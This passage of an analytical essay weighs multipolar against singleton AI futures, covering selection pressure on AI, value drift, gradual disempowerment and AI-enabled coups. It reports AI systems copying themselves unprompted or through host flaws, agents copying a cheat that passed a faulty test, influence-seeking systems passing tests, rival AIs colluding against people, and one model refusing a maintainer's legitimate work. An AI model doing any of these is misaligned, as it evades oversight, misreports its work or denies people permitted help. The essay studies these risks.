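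2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, means that new versions resemble old ones. Copies of a model do, and so does a successor trained from scratch if its developer reuses the old design, data and training tasks.
3. Differential growth means that some variants spread faster than others. A model that sells well runs in more copies, and competitors imitate it.

If all three conditions hold, selection will occur, but they don't determine what it will favour. Hendrycks expects it to favour weak constraints. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus a few more profitable things, so the second company grows faster and others copy its agents. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", a word that here describes the effect of their behaviour, not their intent.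 A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks also notes that a system can spread by appearing useful, even if it isn't.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose 90% of AI systems are aligned, and the rest grow 1% faster in each cycle of copying and replacement. There are nine aligned systems for every unaligned one at the start, and this ratio shrinks by about 1% per cycle. The aligned share falls to half when

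9e^(−0.01t) = 1, so t = ln 9 / 0.01 ≈ 220 cycles

An advantage of this size could arise just because one system helps people and another does not. The AI researcher Beren Millidge notes that friendly AIs would divide their effort between expanding and helping people. If a system that reinvests its whole surplus grows 10% per cycle, one that gives a tenth of its surplus to people grows 9%.

| Aligned share at the start | Growth advantage of unaligned systems, per cycle | Cycles until the aligned share is half |
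|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 44 |
| 90% | 1% | 220 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 691 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,197 |
| 90% | None | Never, since the share stays at 90% |
| 90% | −1% (aligned systems grow faster) | Never, and the share reaches 99% after 240 cycles |

Cutting the initial share of unaligned systems from 10% to 0.1% only about triples the time they take to reach half the population, while cutting their competitive advantage to a tenth multiplies that time by ten. In the long run, the sign and size of the advantage matter much more than how well developers limit the share of unaligned systems at the start.

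Buyers can remove the competitive advantage of misaligned systems by preferring aligned ones, and regulators can remove it with fines. If breaking a rule adds 1% to a company's revenue and regulators catch it 5% of the time, a fine above 20% of revenue makes the offence unprofitable on average.

The change is hard to see early on. If x is the aligned share of systems and s is the advantage of unaligned ones, the aligned share falls by about s × x(1 − x) per cycle. With s at 0.01 and x starting at 0.9, that is 0.09 percentage points per cycle at first and 0.25 points when x is one half. The change is zero when all systems are alike, so variety among AI systems, which helps prevent correlated failures, also gives selection more differences to act on.

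The aligned share falls to half after 220 cycles. If a cycle is the three to six months that developers need to train a successor, that takes 55 to 110 years, and people have plenty of time to react. If agents copy and modify themselves daily, it takes about seven months. Hendrycks thinks several generations could eventually pass within minutes.

The example also leaves out developers' repair of unaligned systems. Suppose they find and successfully retrain a fraction c of these systems in each cycle. If c is at least as large as s, the unaligned systems dwindle. If c is smaller, the aligned share settles at c/s, so an advantage of 1% and a repair rate of 0.8% leave 80% of systems aligned. Developers can also recall a model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

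### Breeding and running wild

The main reply to Hendrycks is that AI systems do not yet reproduce on their own. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but compare it to dog breeding. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. GPT-5 likewise exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild. Developers can select against deceit as well as for ability. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could breed lethal military AI.

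Competition among breeders need not erode safety either. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general AI system can fail in countless ways and its own engineers understand it poorly. Another difference is that a plane crash is obvious and easily traced to one airline, while a gradual harm to which thousands of systems contribute damages no particular company's reputation.

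Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the dispute in *PNAS* in 2026. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the first can easily turn into the second. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may then select for engagement or for evading filters.

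Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Countless medieval farmers developed crops without a central plan, and varied tastes make it less likely that every lineage will end up with the same bad trait. When a platform breeds an addictive system, the harm comes from the owner's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will acquire an animal's drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about drift, because breeders with varied tastes may still all want profit. In the worked example, the aligned share falls just as fast whether the 1% comes from people or from blind selection.

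Another problem, according to Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026), is that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Tests will then miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But no dog could work out which behaviour its breeder was looking for, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which understood its situation might hide its motives. They object that it would already need selfish motives to do so, and that deception therefore can't explain where the selfishness came from.

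Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision, or "going feral", would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves unprompted, and others in which models copied themselves by exploiting flaws in the host computer. Evolution would also need heritable differences and many generations. Once it started, imperfect attempts to remove the copies would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the repair formula, c would fall over time because the easily detected systems would disappear first. Boudry expects aligned AIs to hunt feral ones in a long contest like the one with computer viruses, but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure when a deployment becomes capable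 of evolving, since the line between breeding and an ecosystem is otherwise hard to enforce.

### Drift through mutual influence

Values can also change when no AI system is growing faster than the others. Millidge suggests that AIs that keep learning would revise their opinions through contact with one another. Even random changes would tend to lead away from human values, because almost every direction does. After n random steps of equal size, the typical distance from the starting point is √n steps, so 10,000 small random changes take a system about as far as 100 changes of the same size in one direction.

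Suppose 0.1% of aligned systems drift out of alignment in each cycle, and people repair 0.9% of the unaligned ones. If both groups grow at the same rate, the aligned share settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If repairs then stop, the share falls from 90% to 50% in about 590 cycles.

Today's models limit this kind of drift because conversations do not change their parameters. Influence can spread only through stored memory, shared records (which is how cheating spread among Vaid's programming agents), or text that one model writes and another later trains on. Continual learning would remove this limit.

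AIs may also exchange parts of themselves. Millidge compares sharing weights to bacteria swapping genes. Such sharing could quickly change a whole population and make its members more alike. Boudry and Friederich see this copying as a reason to expect less natural selection, because it mixes separate lineages. But selection can still act on a trait as it moves between lineages, as it does when bacteria spread antibiotic resistance by swapping genes. A harmful but profitable behavior could therefore reach systems whose developers never chose it. A fix could spread the same way if developers want it.

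### Losing influence without a culprit

Three well-known accounts describe how competition could push people aside although nobody intends it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Companies buy AI software that manages staff and recommends profitable decisions. Those that automate slowly fall behind.
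2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people.
3. Banks become too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit.
4. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
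5. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on these companies and cannot stop them. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since it gets there even if its members take turns leading. Realigning one company would therefore change little, and Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well.

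The story has a gap between the second step and the last. A fully automated company that is aligned with its shareholders could trade just as fast without destroying the air those shareholders breathe. Competition would remove such companies only if caring about people made them less productive, meaning that s is above zero. Pollution is the most plausible reason to think s might be above zero, because a company that avoids polluting pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

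Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in *What failure looks like* why the harm could be hard to see. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that voter decide wisely. Competing organisations will therefore use AI mostly to improve what they can measure. A police force, for example, might start by using AI to reduce complaints. Once hiding failures and discouraging complaints becomes easier than preventing crime, the AI does that instead. Officials then see good figures and have no reason to intervene. They can choose a better measure, but as the system grows more complex, they need AI to design it, and that AI also learns by trial and error from something measurable. A state that slows down to fix the problem falls behind economically and militarily.

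Christiano's second worry is closer to Hendrycks's. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would perform well to gain influence, so they would pass the same tests as honest systems, and giving more power to systems that seem nice would reward the appearance. They might behave well until a war or cyberattack caused so many automated systems to fail together that people could not recover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared heavy delegation to having 100 billion employees. By then, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want the change reversed.

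*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose power even if no AI seeks influence. In its account, economies and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If companies have to replace workers with AI to stay competitive, wages shrink, and so does the spending from which companies learn what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. Aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

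People could become richer during much of this process. Suppose human-directed activity is 95% of the economy and grows 3% a year, while AI-directed activity makes up the rest and grows 10% a year. After about 45 years, people direct only half of the economy, but that half is 3.8 times the size of what they directed at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

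If people act while governments still depend on them, they could interrupt this chain by owning shares in AI companies or by taxing the companies and distributing the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such income could keep people prosperous, but doubt that it would preserve people's influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long halt would leave people with work that AI could not do, but it would have to come fairly early, because most businesses have yet to make full use of existing models.

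All three accounts also assume that people will not correct course after early failures, although a world of many systems should give them several chances to learn.

### Whether buyers reward safety

Evidence from 2026 on the sign of s is mixed. Boudry quotes Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has produced better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Boudry adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively. Businesses have reason to want this, since an agent that deceives its own user is a bad product. But higher scores show only that models behave better where developers test them, the weakness that Müller and colleagues identify.

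Buyers have been less willing to accept safeguards that protect other people. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement after business customers objected and OpenAI offered an alternative, though both companies are still building some form of monitoring. When Claude Fable refused to help the maintainer of cohttp with legitimate work, the work went to DeepSeek, a less restricted competitor.

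Strong safeguards have not prevented commercial success. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's despite the restrictions on Fable. Customers may have chosen its models for their ability and put up with the restrictions, so this growth doesn't show that safety itself attracts buyers. Unaligned systems may well be at a competitive disadvantage when their faults hurt the customer, but at an advantage when those faults hurt somebody else. If so, liability rules that make companies pay for harm to outsiders would do more to stop the drift toward unaligned systems than customers' preferences alone.

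## Whether many systems are safer for people than one

A single authority could stop competing AI systems from drifting away from human interests, but if that authority were misaligned, nobody could correct it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that multipolar outcomes are safer for people than unipolar ones. Their policy recommendations all aim at a multipolar outcome, and they note that anyone who disagrees can reverse the recommendations. The disagreement is largely about how many aligned systems people would need and whether different systems would fail for different reasons.

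### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a large population of AIs to a single dominant one, because people could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned with humanity. Suppose each new powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of the AIs will be. Even with too few aligned AIs for a critical mass, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

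The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both cases. With many systems, the actual share is fairly likely to be close to 10% instead of all or nothing, which helps people only if a small share is enough. The table gives the chance of reaching various shares when each system is aligned independently.

| Share of systems that must be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
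| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0 |
| At least half | 10% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

The 65% is the chance that at least one of ten systems is aligned if each independently has a 10% chance (1 − 0.9^10). If people need even three of the ten to be aligned, they are slightly better off relying on a single system.

The 10% is only an assumption, and a higher figure changes the comparison. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least half of ten systems are aligned is more than 99.9%, compared with 90% for a single system. But if one misaligned system could destroy everything, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

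### If the systems stand or fall together

All these figures for many systems assume that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If every developer uses the same alignment method, and it either works for all the systems or fails for all of them, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned stays at 10%. If there is a 50% chance that the systems are linked in this way, and they are otherwise independent, the chance is 38%.

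Running more copies of the same model doesn't raise the chance that at least one system is aligned. Kokotajlo counted ten or so minds in Rodriguez's 80,000 Hours interview, but even those would come from no more than five companies. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 27%. Their chances are probably not independent, though. Models from different companies already share many errors, and according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, developers will probably use broadly similar training for the AI systems that run rival armies.

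Aligning every system with one shared method is sometimes safer than using many methods. If people need 20 aligned systems out of a hundred, a shared method with a 10% chance of working is much more likely to produce them than a hundred independent attempts that each have a 10% chance. Diversity helps when one success is enough, or when most attempts are likely to succeed.

### How many aligned systems are enough

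If only one of ten equally powerful AI systems is aligned, it might be unable to protect anybody. Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that the share of systems that must be aligned to keep people safe depends on the offence-defence balance. If attack is much easier than defence, a single misaligned AI can do immense damage or take over. If defence is at least as easy, a large enough aligned majority can contain a rogue system and shut it down, much as societies with many criminals remain fairly safe.

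A simple formula makes this more precise. Let x be the aligned systems' share of all power, and suppose that one unit of power spent on defence stops k units spent on attack. The aligned systems can then hold off all the others if

kx > 1 − x, or x > 1/(1 + k)

When attack and defence are equally effective, the aligned systems need more than half of all power. A tenth is enough only if defence is more than nine times as effective as attack. If attack is nine times as effective, they need more than 90%. Protection depends on power, not the number of systems, so ten weak aligned systems may protect people less than one strong one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that the constraints on aligned systems may also make them slightly less capable, which is called an "alignment tax".

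The formula assumes that all the misaligned systems attack together. If they are split into two hostile blocs with 45% of the power each, aligned systems with the remaining 10% can give either bloc a majority and ask for protection in return. If one bloc already has 60%, it doesn't need their help.

People and aligned AIs with a small share of resources might also keep a matching share of the future without winning any conflict. Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), starts from a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. If people split into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, no group has reason to expect less than the AI gets, so together they should keep 99%. This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, requires that people can match any strategy the AI might use. If so, people and their aligned AIs in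 the ten-percent case would keep about a tenth of the future, instead of a one-in-ten chance of all of it.

The required assumption is doubtful. Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objects that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one with no such user. Christiano himself worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. An unaligned AI could also benefit from a pandemic or famine, and its human competitors could not safely copy that strategy.

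### Rivals that hold one another to account

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin wants people to use the rivalry between AI systems deliberately. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful people, which is to make them compete under rules in markets, courts, elections and science. Soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he wants to reward them for exposing one another. His proposal has several parts:

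1. Each highly capable AI keeps a proof of identity, its "Soul Kernel", in one particular piece of hardware, though it can do most of its work elsewhere.
2. Customers and other AIs check this proof, and refuse to do business with an AI that has none.
3. A less capable AI needs a registered, higher-ranking one to vouch for it.
4. An AI that exposes a rival's harmful behaviour receives more memory, processing power or other resources.
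5. An AI that loses its kernel, for instance after a court case, has to find another trusted host or become an outlaw.

A system of rival AIs that watch one another might keep working after AI becomes too fast and complex for human regulators, because the watchers would improve along with the systems they watch. People also wouldn't have to list every forbidden behaviour in advance. But the rivals need to be separate and roughly equal in strength. Brin (2023) adds in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* that AIs controlled by one corporation or politburo cannot be rivals. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin also asks for a diversity of designs and minds.

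Diversity among AIs makes it much more likely that at least one will report misconduct. Suppose ten AIs notice a rival's misconduct, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The misconduct goes unreported about 3% of the time if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if they share a disposition and all decide alike. Current agents have a mixed record on reporting misconduct. In Vaid's programming experiments, most agents copied a cheat after seeing it accepted, although Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

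*Friendlier AI through politics*, an early reply to Brin, points out that Brin's AIs compete "politely, and under civil rules". AIs that refrain from using force on each other already have part of the alignment that the competition is supposed to make unnecessary. Human courts work partly because the police are stronger than any litigant, but Brin's scheme has only a boycott to enforce its rules.

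The rivals might also find it more profitable to cooperate against people. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The tribe offers to help one power trap the other. Before the tribe and that power meet again, the two powers talk many times about trade, territory and other matters more important to them than the tribe. Each works out what the tribe is planning, and the intended victim makes the other power a better offer. They then divide the land between them, although they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe. On this account, rivals exclude weaker parties because they negotiate with one another faster and more often.

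The analogy fits AI agents that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one. It fits less well if people control the channels the agents use to communicate. It also assumes that none of the AIs is aligned. A single aligned AI could represent people in the negotiations, which is the hope behind the ten-percent thought experiment. Without one, McCluskey warns, AIs could respect checks and balances among themselves and still govern people without any checks.

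### The dangers of a single controller

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future. In his "Singleton" world, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build an extremely powerful AI, and safety depends on how well they design that one system. In his "Plural" world, billions of people have access to many AI models, and safety comes from distributed power. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the Plural world. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI is based on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a Singleton.

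Naam defines a Singleton more narrowly than Bostrom, whose definition includes a democratic world government that lets many AI systems compete within limits. A world with such a government would have much of what Naam values in a Plural world.

History is better evidence for Naam's fear of tyranny than for his confidence that people can survive every widely available technology. Earlier inventions such as the printing press could not kill most of humanity. If 1% of major inventions could, there would still be a 61% chance of 50 harmless ones in a row, so such a run would give people little reason to rule out a deadly one. A reader of Naam's essay made a similar objection, asking others to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

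In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute thinks that the dangers of central control have received too little attention. Duettmann acknowledges that a multipolar world could spread dangerous technology, suffer repeated takeover attempts and get stuck in harmful patterns of competition, but argues that a single controller could permanently impose its values on people who reject them. Control of everything also attracts ruthless people, so an organisation with good founders may end up with bad leaders. Its technology would be a single target for thieves and extortionists, and it would probably have fewer outsiders testing its AI for deception than a whole industry would.

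Duettmann also sees a danger before any singleton exists. A nuclear power that believes a rival is about to take control of the world may strike first, even if the rival's project would have failed.

Bostrom acknowledges many of these risks. A bad state today may lose ground to better-run states, and its people may emigrate or copy reforms from abroad. None of this could happen inside a bad singleton. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

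Better alignment does not remove the risk of tyranny, because a perfectly obedient AI may obey the wrong person. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* concludes that leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that obstacle. Forethought recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to the best ones among several parties.

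### More than one attempt

Millidge's main argument for many systems is that they let people learn from mistakes in alignment. If the first powerful AI becomes a singleton, its developer has to align it correctly on the first attempt. If it is misaligned but remains one system among many, people can study what went wrong, and a better model will probably replace it soon. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen a similar language model. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well only after several years of trial and error with earlier systems.

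Repeated attempts to build an aligned system help only if people survive the failures. Suppose the chance of success rises from 10% on the first attempt to 20%, 30% and 40% on the next three. If every failure is harmless, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 70%. If each failure has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of succeeding before a catastrophe falls to 49%. If every failure causes one, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single attempt. Failed systems may also remain in the population, and later aligned systems would then have to contain them.

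### The case for a protective singleton

Some dangers come from having many independent powers. Bostrom's 2005 paper gives the examples of arms races, which use up resources even if no war follows, and a race to colonise space, which burns up resources everyone could have shared. Independent powers may also be unable to stop competition from favouring harmful kinds of AI, whereas a singleton could change which kinds prosper. If people set up a fair singleton early, no state or small group could later gain a decisive strategic advantage and take everything for itself.

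In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom adds the danger of technologies that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to avoid the subject without telling them why. A government ban would have made physicists curious, and foreign scientists would have made the discovery anyway. Eventually somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would then have destroyed more.

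The number of people with access to a technology that could cause a catastrophe matters as much as their motives. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. The chance of at least one use in a year is 1% among 10,000 people and more than 99.9% among ten million. AI could spread this ability widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough. As *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues, one owner could eventually order an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

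Bostrom leaves open whether any technology is this dangerous, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that none is. His remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which need not involve a single dominant AI. To limit biological risks, for example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.

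War between AI systems is another danger for people, even if some of the systems are fighting to protect them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, and that if this risk were high enough, gambling on a single AI could be safer. That gamble happens once, while the risk of war recurs every year. If AI wars had a 2% annual chance of wiping out humanity, people would have a 13% chance of surviving a century, little better than the 10% chance that a single AI is aligned. If the annual risk were 0.1%, their chance of surviving the century would be 90%.

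### Depending on AI for protection from AI

People may need AI to protect them from other AI, whether there is one dominant system or many. The Planned Obsolescence post compares this to police officers who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fast, subtle fraud, and armies may come to depend on it to resist other countries' AI-run armies.

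If one company moved far ahead, its AI might be the only one able to detect its own misconduct. In the post's example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. With several AI defenders, people could replace one that betrayed them, provided the others stayed loyal. But if the defenders of two rival countries were both misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. Competition can make it less dangerous to depend on AI defenders, but people still need some way to check them.

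### The paradox about defences

Security measures such as patches to shared software stop a misaligned AI from disabling people's systems, but they also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. Millidge calls this a paradox, because many safety efforts push the world towards a multipolar outcome that may be more dangerous than a good singleton.

Let d be the chance that the leading AI becomes dominant, p the chance that it is aligned, and M the chance that people do well in a multipolar world. Their overall chance is

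dp + (1 − d)M

Better defences lower d, which helps people if M is greater than p. With p = 0.3 and M = 0.5, lowering d from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the overall chance from 38% to 44%. If p were 0.7, the same change would lower the overall chance from 62% to 56%. Defences can also raise M by protecting people from attacks in a multipolar world, in which case holding M fixed understates their value.

Millidge concludes that if a singleton is likely to be bad, even a developer that cannot win should try to stay close behind the leader, because this leaves the leader less time to become dominant. But the Planned Obsolescence post notes that a tighter race also leaves developers less time for safety. If racing lowers d to 0.3 but also lowers p to 0.2 and M to 0.4, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 38% to 34%. Better defences can prevent domination without reducing the time for safety.

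### What each remedy depends on

Each of the main remedies makes sense under some assumptions and could do harm under others.

| Remedy | Premise | Danger if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Open access to models and research | Many honest users can find and correct faults faster than a few bad ones can exploit them | One user causes irreversible harm |
| Antitrust rules and purchases from several suppliers | Separate companies build AI that fails in different ways, and rivalry does not erode safety | Several companies race towards the same failure |
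| Limits on proliferation | A few holders of dangerous abilities are easier to control than many, and others cannot soon catch up | The holders gain unaccountable power |
| International control | Countries can verify compliance and keep the controlling body accountable | One body imposes its mistakes on everyone |

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues for wider access in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He compares AI safety to aviation and medicine, which improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a research commons, rather than openness at all costs, with enough computing power and funding for independent scientists to work on the most advanced AI, though he accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. The comparison with aviation depends on failures being limited, because investigators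 can learn from a plane crash when the rest of the aviation system is still intact.

Antitrust enforcement and government purchasing can keep several suppliers in business. Forethought wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that no single company's AI controls them all. Two suppliers that rent the same base model would not meet this aim. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn against simply increasing the number of AI projects. More projects would shorten the leader's head start, but they would make it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable it.

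The remedies conflict less if governments apply them to different kinds of AI. They could restrict the ability to design pathogens to a few monitored laboratories while many companies sell general AI systems. An international body could inspect those laboratories without owning any AI. This combination becomes impossible if dangerous abilities cannot be removed from general AI systems, because every company selling one would then need the same restrictions as the laboratories.
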